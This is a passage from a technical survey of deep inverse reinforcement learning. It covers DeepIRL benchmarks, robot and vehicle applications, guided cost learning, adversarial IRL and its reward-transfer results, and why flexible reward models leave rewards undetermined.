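The gradient for w is the sum of the errors times h, or 2(0.224) − 0.212 − 0.012 = 0.224. For u₁, only the two cells near colour 1 count, and their errors sum to 0.224 − 0.212 = 0.012. For u₂, the sum is 0.224 − 0.012 = 0.212. After a step of size 1, the expected visits are 0.66, 0.15 and 0.19, which is closer to the expert's behaviour. The step changed w, as in the linear method, and also changed the feature h, which now depends more on colour 2 than on colour 1.

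How long a trained DeepIRL network takes to compute a reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas GPIRL compares each new state with all its inducing points. Wulfmeier and colleagues consider this advantage important for robots that collect demonstrations for as long as they operate.

### Objectworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy but included 30% random actions.

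On Objectworld, GPIRL found a good reward from only a few demonstrations. DeepIRL needed more, but then performed equally well in training and on transfer. This was true whether the features were distances or yes-or-no indicators. The linear maximum entropy method again did much worse.

When the researchers added more distractor colours, both nonlinear methods handled them, but DeepIRL overfitted slightly more than GPIRL. They attribute this to the network using its spare capacity to fit the distractors. The methods' penalties may also contribute, because GPIRL's prior concentrates relevance in a few features, while DeepIRL's penalty shrinks all weights alike.

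Objectworld therefore gives no reason to prefer a neural network to GPIRL when demonstrations are scarce. Its reward depends on only two distances, and cells with similar distances mostly have similar rewards, as GPIRL's kernel assumes.

### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed Binaryworld to violate that assumption. Each cell of the grid is randomly blue or red, and the learner receives nine indicators for each state, one for the colour of each cell in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

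Of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, 126 have four blue cells and 126 have five, so 252 have a non-zero reward. Each earlier method has a different difficulty with this rule.

- **Linear rewards.** The nine cells play the same part, so the best weighted sum gives them equal weights. The least-squares fit over all the patterns is −0.109(k − 4.5). It explains about 5% of the variance in the reward, and it ranks a square with no blue cells highest, although the true reward there is 0.
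- **GPIRL.** Take any pattern with four blue cells. Nine other patterns differ from it in one cell. Five of those have a reward of −1, four have a reward of 0 and none has a reward of +1. The kernel gives the highest correlations to exactly these patterns. Changing the relevance weights does not help, because all nine cells matter equally.
- **BNP-FIRL.** Listing all the patterns with a non-zero reward takes 252 formulas.

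A network can represent the same reward with four rectified linear units:

r = relu(k − 3) − 3relu(k − 4) + 3relu(k − 5) − relu(k − 6)

| k | relu(k − 3) | −3relu(k − 4) | 3relu(k − 5) | −relu(k − 6) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | −9 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | −12 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
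| 9 | 6 | −15 | 12 | −3 | 0 |

The coefficients follow from the shape of the reward as a function of k. The reward is flat up to k = 3, rises by 1 from 3 to 4, falls by 2 from 4 to 5, rises by 1 from 5 to 6, and is flat from there on. Its slope therefore changes by +1, −3, +3 and −1 at k = 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each unit produces one of these changes.

The network does not need k as an input, because its four hidden units each give all nine indicators a weight of 1 and have biases of −3, −4, −5 and −6 respectively. The hidden layer has 40 parameters and the output layer has 4. Every demonstration helps to set all 44, whichever patterns it passes through, so the network can predict the reward of a pattern that no demonstration contained.

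The formula proves that a suitable network exists, but not that gradient ascent will find one. In the experiment, though, DeepIRL clearly outperformed the other methods, both in training and on transfer. With 128 demonstrations, it reconstructed the reward map accurately. GPIRL's reward was correct for some of the patterns in the demonstrations but wrong for new ones, and its reward map was too smooth. It needed many more demonstrations to do well. BNP-FIRL also did poorly.

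Later results match the earlier ones for the linear methods but are more favorable to GPIRL. Jin and colleagues found that GPIRL performed satisfactorily on the training grid, and that their deep Gaussian process was much better only on transfer. They did not test DeepIRL, so it is unclear which of the two deep models is better.

In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) made Binaryworld harder by mixing unlabeled demonstrations from experts with three different rewards. In their network, a shared part with five hidden layers computes features, and each reward is a linear function of them. The network had a much lower expected value difference than two methods whose rewards were linear in the supplied features, including in new environments. It also did better on a grid where the true rewards were linear, so part of the improvement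 must come from something other than nonlinear features.

Binaryworld suits neural networks about as well as Objectworld suits BNP-FIRL. Its reward rule depends on a sum, which is easy for a network to learn because its units compute sums. The designers also supplied exactly the nine cells that determine the reward.

### Learning spatial features with convolutions

The indicators for the surrounding cells in Binaryworld and the distances in Objectworld are hand-designed spatial features. In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced them with a set of maps, one for each type of object, which record only whether each cell contains an object of that type.

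The network must learn to extract features of each cell's surroundings, and it uses convolutions to do this. A 3 by 3 convolutional filter has nine weights for each input map. The network places the filter over every cell, computes the weighted sum of the values under it and writes the result into a new map. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a filter that learns to detect a pattern in one part of the grid also detects it in every other part. In Binaryworld, a filter whose nine weights all equal 1 computes k. The four units in the formula above become four such filters with different biases.

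In the earlier experiments, the filters were one cell wide, so each state's reward depended only on its own features. The new network had five layers, with 3 by 3 filters in the first two. On both benchmarks it needed more demonstrations than the network with designed features, since it had more weights to fit, but it approached the same performance as the number of demonstrations grew.

It could not have done better, because the designers computed the true reward from the supplied features. Wulfmeier and colleagues expect learned features to matter more in real problems, where reducing an image to a few designed features loses information. To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, they suggest first training the filters on images without demonstrations, because such images are much easier to collect.

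This experiment removed the hand-made distances and neighbourhoods, but a person still has to make four choices:

- **The input channels.** If two objects look the same in every input map, no filter can separate them.
- **The grid.** Convolutions require states on a regular grid, and anything smaller than a cell disappears.
- **The receptive field.** This is the area of the input that can affect one cell's reward, and it depends on the number and width of the filters.
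- **The dynamics.** Soft value iteration and visit propagation both use the transition probabilities, so someone has to supply them.

The choice of receptive field can build in a good deal of knowledge about the true reward. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters cover a 5 by 5 square. In Choi and Kim's version of Objectworld, the reward depends on whether colour 1 is less than 3 cells away. If distance is measured in a straight line, the cells less than 3 away form exactly a 5 by 5 square, because its corners are 2.8 cells from the centre and the nearest cells outside it are 3 away. With only one such layer, some cells with different rewards would have had identical inputs.

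Later methods no longer require known dynamics. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes them as extensions of DeepIRL that use sampling or adversarial training.

### Path planning in Milton Keynes

DeepIRL's first large test was on a vehicle that carries people along footpaths and cycle lanes. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) equipped a golf cart with laser scanners, and 13 people drove it around the English city of Milton Keynes over a year. The researchers cut more than 120 km of driving into over 25,000 paths, each about 15 metres long, and kept 5% of them for testing.

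For each path, they divided a 25-by-25-metre square into cells 25 cm wide, which gives 10,000 states. The network received three numbers per cell: the average height of the laser points, the variance of their height, and whether the cell was visible to the scanners. It returned a cost for every cell.

They compared three networks with the cost function that engineers had designed for the vehicle. That function treats cells with a large height variance as obstacles and widens them by the radius of the vehicle. The standard network was similar to the one in the 2015 experiments. The pooling network summarises small groups of cells, which makes it less sensitive to the exact position of a pattern. The multi-scale network combines a pooling branch with one that keeps the exact positions.

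| Measure (lower is better) | Standard | Pooling | Multi-scale | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of human paths | 69.35 | 69.73 | 65.39 | 78.13 |
| Distance between predicted and human paths | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| Drivable paths rejected | 47.1% | 100% | 20.6% | 44.1% |

The first two rows favour the learned costs, because the networks trained on human driving while the engineers designed their function for safety. The last row is a fairer comparison. The researchers made up paths that end in a collision, set each network's threshold so that it rejected all of them, and counted how many real human-driven paths the network also rejected. The multi-scale network rejected less than half as many as the designed function. The other two networks did no better than the designed function, so the architecture mattered as much as learning the cost.

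In another test, one scanner was tilted by as little as one degree. This error raises the measured height variance of flat ground far from the vehicle, so the designed function marked obstacles everywhere and rejected 97.1% of the drivable paths. A multi-scale network trained on the miscalibrated data rejected 52.5%. People had driven over the false obstacles in the demonstrations, and the laser points there formed different patterns from those of real walls.

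Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the costs as learned directly from raw sensor measurements, which is true of the spatial features, such as the shape of a kerb or a bollard. But they chose the statistics used as the three input channels, and one of these, height variance, is the main quantity in the designed cost function. None of the three channels records colour or texture.

### Starting from a designed cost function

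In a follow-up, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) brought back some of the designed knowledge. They point out that the error μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)] is close to zero in states that neither the expert nor the model's policy visits. The network therefore gets almost no training signal for stairs or steep slopes that both avoid, and its estimates of their cost depend on their similarity to more familiar terrain.

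They solved this by training the network in two stages. It first learned to reproduce the engineers' cost map, which has a value in every cell, and then trained on the demonstrations as before. They used the same collection of driving data but shorter paths, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from human paths |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | 56.402 | 0.286 |
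| Learned from demonstrations only | 47.535 | 0.218 |
| Learned after training on the designed costs | 46.767 | 0.182 |

The first stage changed the likelihood only slightly but the distance more, and the network became noticeably better at recognising paths that lead to collisions. The network also corrected some of the engineers' mistakes. The function they designed used a single height threshold, so it marked slopes as obstacles and some stairs as drivable. After the second stage, the network classified both correctly.

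The designed cost map is a milder assumption than a fixed list of features, because it sets where training starts and training on the demonstrations can change the costs it assigns. Where there are no demonstrations, however, the network's costs still depend largely on what the engineers believed. The input channels also limited what the network could learn. Wulfmeier and colleagues mention that grass can look much like a path in the laser data, even though the vehicle should stay off grass.

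### Docking a vessel

Researchers have since applied the method to many kinds of vehicle, often with more designed inputs than the 2015 experiments had. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel from Expert* (Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula, 2024) applies it to docking a simulated boat. Four of the harbour's eight bays are occupied at random, and the boat must reach the nearest free one.

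The researchers designed all the reward inputs. Four maps show the obstacles, the closeness of each cell to the goal, the goal region and the boat's recent path. Other channels contain the boat's velocity, its rate of turn and the coordinates of each cell. The network learned convolutional features from these inputs, but the closeness map already contains much of the information a docking reward needs.

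The expert was a path-planning algorithm, which generated 500 paths for training and 50 for testing. Vijayakumar and colleagues show maps in which the learned policy heads for free bays and stays still once docked. They report no error rates and no comparison with a linear reward, so it is hard to tell whether the neural network was necessary.

### Driving in Las Vegas

Two planners from the self-driving car company Motional avoid solving a decision process during training. They generate a limited set of candidate trajectories, and a network scores each one. The probability of a trajectory follows the maximum entropy formula, with the candidates in place of all possible paths.

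The first planner is DriveIRL. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) designed six groups of inputs for its scoring network. These include the time until a collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and how well the trajectory keeps to the speed limit. The network learned to combine these inputs from about 556 hours of human driving.

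They also retrained the network with each group of features left out, which directly measures the effect of losing it. Without the time until a collision, the collision score rose from 0.001 to 0.055. Without the car's recent movements, the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.697. The remaining inputs could not make up for either loss, although the network could combine them in any way.

The second planner, TreeIRL, uses more learned inputs. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (*TreeIRL*, 2025) tested it on public roads. Its scoring network receives the candidate trajectory, a description of the scene and an encoding of that scene. Another network produces the encoding, which it learned to do by predicting the movements of other road users. The underlying description is still engineered and consists of a list of objects with their positions and speeds, a map and a route.

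TreeIRL also has a second, hand-written reward that penalises collisions, small gaps, jerk, strong acceleration and departures from the speed limit, with weights set by hand. A tree search simulates sequences of braking and accelerating, concentrates on those that do well under this reward and passes 100 candidates to the scoring network. The network, trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then picks the most human-like candidate, so it can only choose among options that the hand-written reward already favours.

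Tomov and colleagues also drove with the search alone, which makes it possible to see what the learned score adds:

| Miles per event on public roads | Search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver takes over | 7.68 | 17.89 |
| Uncomfortable driving | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| Jerky driving | 2.83 | 13.42 |

The learned score seems to help, most clearly with jerky driving. The takeover rates are less certain, because each is based on only about 15 takeovers, over 116 miles for the search and 268 miles for TreeIRL. The drivers also decided for themselves when to take over. The two planners were much closer in simulation, where the search had front collisions in about 4% of runs and TreeIRL in about 3%. Tomov and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one in future work.

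### Inputs from vision models

A robot that navigates by camera can do without an engineered list of objects. In *CREStE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) argue that such lists always leave out something a robot will meet in a city. They train an encoder to reproduce the outputs of two large vision models: DINOv2, whose features reflect what things are, and Segment Anything, which separates one object from another. The encoder turns a camera image and a sparse depth measurement into an overhead map of the ground. A second network computes the reward from this map.

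The reward inputs are therefore learned, but from large collections of images rather than from demonstrations. The designers still chose the two vision models and the separate map layers for fixed objects, moving objects and elevation.

In tests in six urban environments, the robot needed 70% fewer human interventions per mission than with existing methods, and it completed a 2 km route in an unfamiliar area with a single intervention. Ordinary demonstrations were not enough to train the reward because, according to Zhang and colleagues, even large sets of them give too little guidance about which visual cues matter most. The system therefore picks out difficult scenes, and people mark alternative paths in them that the robot should not take.

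## Learning rewards from raw states by sampling and adversarial training

DeepIRL plans over a finite list of states with known transition probabilities. A robot arm's joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so its states can't be listed, and nobody can write down exactly what happens when its gripper presses a plate into a rack. Two later methods train a reward network without a list of states or known transitions. Guided cost learning estimates the sum over paths from paths the robot has tried. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, then extracts a reward from the classifier.

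### Estimating the sum over paths

The maximum entropy likelihood contains Z, the sum of exp(r(ζ)) over all possible paths. With continuous states, this sum becomes an integral that the learner cannot compute exactly. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it by importance sampling. The learner draws M paths from a distribution q and divides each path's contribution by its probability under q:

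Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

The division keeps the paths that q favours from counting too much. If wⱼ is the j-th term of the sum, the gradient for N demonstrations is

∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇r(ζᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ ∇r(ζⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

This is the usual difference between the expert and the model, with weighted samples in place of the exact expected visits.

The estimate depends heavily on q. Suppose there are 1,000 possible paths, of which 10 have a total reward of 6 and the rest have 0. Then Z is 10e⁶ + 990, or about 5,024. A learner that draws 20 paths uniformly misses all 10 good paths 82% of the time and then estimates Z at 1,000. If it draws one good path, its estimate jumps to about 21,000. If q picks a good path half the time, every term is either 1,980 or about 8,069, so the estimate always lies between those numbers. If q is proportional to exp(r), every term equals Z, so one sample gives the exact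 value.

### Guided cost learning

The best q depends on the reward, which the learner does not know yet. Guided cost learning therefore improves both in alternation:

1. Run the current controller on the robot to get a few new paths.
2. Add them to the earlier samples and update the reward network with the gradient above.
3. Fit a linear approximation of the dynamics around the new paths, and use it to improve the controller under the new reward without changing it too much.

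The controller's objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which brings its paths closer to the ideal distribution. On a toy problem with a known answer, removing this bonus left the learned paths with no variation, and removing the importance weights gave them too much.

When the learner used small batches, Finn and colleagues had to include demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise, the learner could keep raising the reward of the demonstrated paths without raising its estimate of Z.

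A network with thousands of parameters can explain a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so the method adds two penalties. Let cₜ be the cost at step t of a path:

smoothness = Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

progress = Σₜ max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)²

A path with costs 10, 8, 6 and 4 has no penalty, while one with costs 10, 4, 8 and 2 has a smoothness penalty of 200 and, if it is a demonstration, a progress penalty of 9. In simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, the smoothness penalty helped in all four settings tested, and the arm could not insert the peg without it. The progress penalty helped in three of the settings.

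These penalties replace some of the structure that designed features would provide. The second penalty suits tasks that consist of getting steadily closer to a goal, such as stacking plates, but not tasks like patrolling a building.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed robot. In one task, it had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A cost function they wrote by hand had made the robot move too aggressively, and it cracked a plate. In the other task, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm.

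The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also uses importance sampling but does not adapt q. The last column shows the results of training a new controller on the learned cost, which was kept fixed.

| Task and cost function | Relative entropy method | Controller from guided cost learning | New controller, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
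| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The plate figures are success rates, and the pouring figures measure how many of the 15 almonds ended up in the target cup. The last row shows that pouring needed learned composite features.

The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters more for reward learning. The successful controller came from running the whole method, including more cost learning, on the new cup position. The cost alone worked poorly there. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. The robot is still useful, but discarding the cost loses the main advantage of a reward over a copied policy.

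The network's inputs were also less raw than the joint angles and camera pixels. In the plate task, the inputs were the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the target, so a person had already done the subtraction that lets the cost apply to other slots. In the pouring task, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) supplied feature points from 3,000 images of the demonstrations. The researchers tried to learn costs directly from pixels, but the problem was too underdetermined.

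*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) describes a similar difficulty with AIRL on Atari games. Compressing the screen with an autoencoder improved the results substantially, but they remained far below expert level.

### A classifier that contains a reward

AIRL builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish artificial examples from real ones and a generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) shows that a sample-based form of maximum entropy learning is equivalent to training such a pair if the discriminator also receives the probability the generator assigns to each example.

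Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a practical algorithm. They found that classifying whole paths gave very noisy estimates, so their discriminator classifies single steps. In its simplest form, it is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a neural network. D estimates the probability that the step came from the expert. The algorithm alternates between training D on steps from both sources and training π with the reward

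log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Suppose the expert takes an action with probability 0.6 and the learner takes it with probability 0.2. A well-trained discriminator has exp f = 0.6, so D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The learner gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, for the action, so the learner takes it more often. When the learner's probability reaches 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to 0, but f still equals log 0.6.

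*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents a method designed to extract a policy directly. The method has no separate function f, so its ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere by the end of training and leaves no reward to use in a new environment.

### Why a reward for actions can fail when the dynamics change

At the end of training, f(s, a) is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. By the softened planning equations, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the action's advantage. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but it depends on where each action leads in that environment.

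Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state example. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. A learner whose reward can depend on actions may instead return a reward of 1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 elsewhere. Action a is the best choice in S under both rewards.

Now suppose the actions swap destinations. Under the true reward, the agent should switch to b. But it still receives the learned reward for choosing a, so it keeps going to B.

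The learned reward is a shaped version of the true one, with potentials of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for S. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy when the dynamics change only if the reward can depend on the next state s′. A reward that depends only on s and a still includes the potential of the state that the action led to under the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that leads to the same optimal policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

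### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL therefore splits f into two functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first term, g, is the reward that the learner keeps. The other two form a shaping term with potential h, which accounts for the long-term value of states in the training environment. The algorithm also runs with g(s, a), but then g can contain shaping too.

Fu and colleagues prove that g(s) equals the true reward plus a constant, and h(s) equals the expert's value function V(s) plus a constant, under these assumptions:

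- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- Each action has a single, certain outcome.
- Training reaches the optimal f.
- The states satisfy a "decomposability condition", which connects them all in a way explained below.

The proof starts from the fact that the optimal f is the advantage, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions for f equal and collecting the terms in s′ gives

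g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′))

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h has the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The decomposability condition requires every pair of states to be linked, so V − h is the same everywhere. Therefore h = V + c for some constant c, and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

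A grid in which the agent can stay still or move to a neighbouring cell satisfies the condition. If the agent must move at every step, it alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard. The condition then fails because no square leads to both colours, and g could include a bonus on every white square. The bonus would not affect the agent's choices in training, because the agent collects it on every second step whatever it does. In a new grid where the agent can stand still, the bonus could make it stop on a white square.

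Random outcomes cause another problem. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a middle state leads to itself or to either of two dead ends, each with probability 1/3. All three states are linked, but the shaping term in the middle state depends only on the average of their potentials, so the potentials need not be equal.

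Zhang and colleagues propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. However, their proof averages over the expert's actions. For any discount factor below 1, the averaged equations have a solution for every possible error in the state rewards, so the proof cannot establish that the error is constant.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran two transfer tests in a physics simulator. In the first, a point had to get around a wall to a goal, and the opening moved from the left in training to the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and two of its front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test. In both, the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward, which they kept fixed. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

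| Method | Reward inputs | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-path adversarial method | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-path adversarial method | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Adversarial imitation, policy copied over | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | n/a | −8.45 | 315.5 |

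With the state-only reward, the maze agent did almost as well as with the true reward, and the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs. The state-action reward encouraged the maze agent to take its old route, which was now blocked. The whole-path method failed with either reward, so limiting the reward's input to states was not enough.

The comparison shows that a network's inputs determine its hypothesis space. Every state-only reward is also a state-action reward that ignores the action, so the larger space contained the rewards that transferred well. But nothing in the demonstrations favored those rewards, and AIRL learned others. Fu and colleagues got better transfer by removing the action from the inputs, which required knowing beforehand that it should not matter much.

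These experiments also restricted g to a linear function, while h was a neural network, so the reward had no learned composite features. A linear reward can work well if the simulator already provides the relevant quantities, such as the ant's forward velocity.

Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811.2.

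### Later attempts to reproduce the results

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reran both tests and again found that state-only AIRL did better. It scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.51 on the ant, while the state-action version scored −19.28 and 46.12. They point out that rewards for walking and running usually include a penalty for large motor forces, which a state-only reward cannot express. Their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

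Their alternative keeps the action as an input but regularises training with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It scored −7.01 in the maze and 348.43 on the ant, compared with −4.98 and 432.66 for policies trained on the true reward. Removing the action is the simplest way to get a reward that transfers, but these results show that a reward can also transfer with the action included.

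*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) tested AIRL in the same type of maze and found a less favourable result. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored well, at around −5. Policies trained from scratch on those rewards did badly even in the original maze, scoring −27.3 with the state-only reward and −30.7 with the state-action one. In the altered maze, they scored −22.7 and −29.0. The learned rewards seem to have been reasonable only for steps that the original policies took, much like the local costs of guided cost learning.

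Fu and colleagues had trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations to reduce this danger. The reward in the 2020 test was a small neural network instead of a linear function, but Qureshi and colleagues got good transfer with a network of the same size, so the larger hypothesis space cannot fully explain the failure.

Two other papers also had trouble with AIRL. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its version could not relearn to run on the original disabled ant, and that its maze results varied widely. In *f-IRL* (2020), AIRL reached at most 19% of the expert's return on four standard tasks, even after extensive tuning. The f-IRL method, which also learns a state-only reward, scored 141.1 on the disabled ant. The paper lists 130.3 for AIRL, exactly the original figure, so that number does not appear to come from an independent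 replication.

Zhang and colleagues blame some of these failures on soft actor-critic, which several later papers, including *f-IRL*, used to train the policy. This algorithm adds a bonus for random actions. If the expert did not receive such a bonus, the learned reward has to compensate for it, and the correction depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with a standard algorithm and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment. In five transfer tests on mazes and ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while learning the reward with soft actor-critic did poorly.

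*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) similarly attributes poor transfer to variance in policy training, not to AIRL's basic design.

A test on Arctic shipping routes complicates the comparison with adversarial imitation. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) froze several learned rewards and trained new agents on them to reach goals held out from training. The agents succeeded in 59.1% of episodes with AIRL's reward and 61.7% with a signal from the adversarial imitation discriminator, compared with 8.9% for random actions. A discriminator can retain useful information in practice because training stops before its output reaches the ideal 0.5 everywhere. New goals are also a different challenge from new dynamics. A state-only reward transferred best in the study, with a score of 0.809.

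### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Another way to separate a reward from the dynamics is to observe experts with the same goal in different environments. If the destinations in the three-state example were swapped, the expert would choose b, which would rule out a reward for choosing a. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any dynamics. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

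Such demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore have the learner choose which dynamics to request a demonstration under next. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed in their experiments.

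## Why a flexible reward model leaves the reward undetermined

Instead of designing features by hand, researchers can give a large enough neural network every raw input that might matter and let it build the features. This makes the hypothesis space more likely to contain the true reward, but it also adds many false rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, as AIRL's state-action rewards did in the maze.

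### Two features that always agree

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office. Feature 1 counts the carpeted stretches of corridor on a path, and feature 2 counts the quiet ones. In the training building, the carpeted stretches are exactly the quiet ones, so every path ζ has the same total n(ζ) of both features. The maximum entropy model then gives

P(ζ | w) = exp((w₁ + w₂) n(ζ)) / Σ_ζ′ exp((w₁ + w₂) n(ζ′))

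The likelihood depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each demonstration has the same probability under the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). Ten thousand demonstrations would give a precise estimate of the sum but no information about how to divide it between the two weights. A Bayesian learner's posterior odds between (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore equal its prior odds.

The learner still returns a pair of weights. The gradient is the same for both, so gradient ascent from (0, 0) keeps them equal and might end at (0.5, 0.5). A penalty on squared weights also favours this solution. The even split comes from the optimiser or the penalty, not from the person's behaviour.

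Now the robot moves to a building with two routes. Route A has three carpeted stretches, all noisy, and route B has two quiet stretches with bare floors. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the robot values A at 1.5 and B at 1, so it takes A. If the person cares only about quiet, with true weights of (0, 1), this loses 2 units of reward. A single demonstration in the new building would have helped a great deal, because the person takes route B with probability 0.88 if the weights are (0, 1) and 0.05 if they are (1, 0). Seeing that choice once shifts the odds toward (0, 1) by a factor of about 19.

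A network makes the ambiguity much larger. If ten yes-or-no features always agree in training, the learner sees only states where all ten are 0 or all ten are 1. Even if it knew the rewards of both kinds of state, a linear reward would have 9 undetermined numbers. A network can give each of the 1,024 combinations its own reward, which would leave 1,022 values undetermined. In practice, the network's architecture and training favour some reward functions over others, but that preference is again an assumption about the reward.

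### What a known policy determines

Skalse and Abate analysed how much a learner could infer about the reward if it knew the expert's exact policy in every state. This depends on how the expert turns rewards into actions. They consider optimal, maximum entropy and Boltzmann-rational experts. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), as in BNP-FIRL.

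For both noisy experts, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each outcome is equivalent to 2 for one and 0 for the other.

An optimal policy determines much less. It shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are, so the rewards of the other actions can change freely as long as those actions stay worse.

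| Expert | Does the policy determine the optimal policies? | Does it determine the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | yes, if the expert uses every optimal action | no, except in trivial cases |
| Boltzmann-rational | yes | yes |
| Maximum entropy | yes | yes |

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The last column follows from this theorem. A noisy expert is therefore more informative than a perfect one, because how often the expert makes each mistake shows how much reward that mistake loses.

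These guarantees hold only in the training environment. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching Y changes nothing in training. If the probabilities in a new environment are 0.51 and 0.49, the same change adds 20 to the action's expected reward, which could outweigh everything else. A different discount factor causes a similar problem. Shaping with discount γ₁ adds

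γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part does not change which policies are optimal for an agent with discount γ₂, but the last term adds a bonus for reaching states with a high potential. If γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and the potential is 1,000, the bonus is 10.

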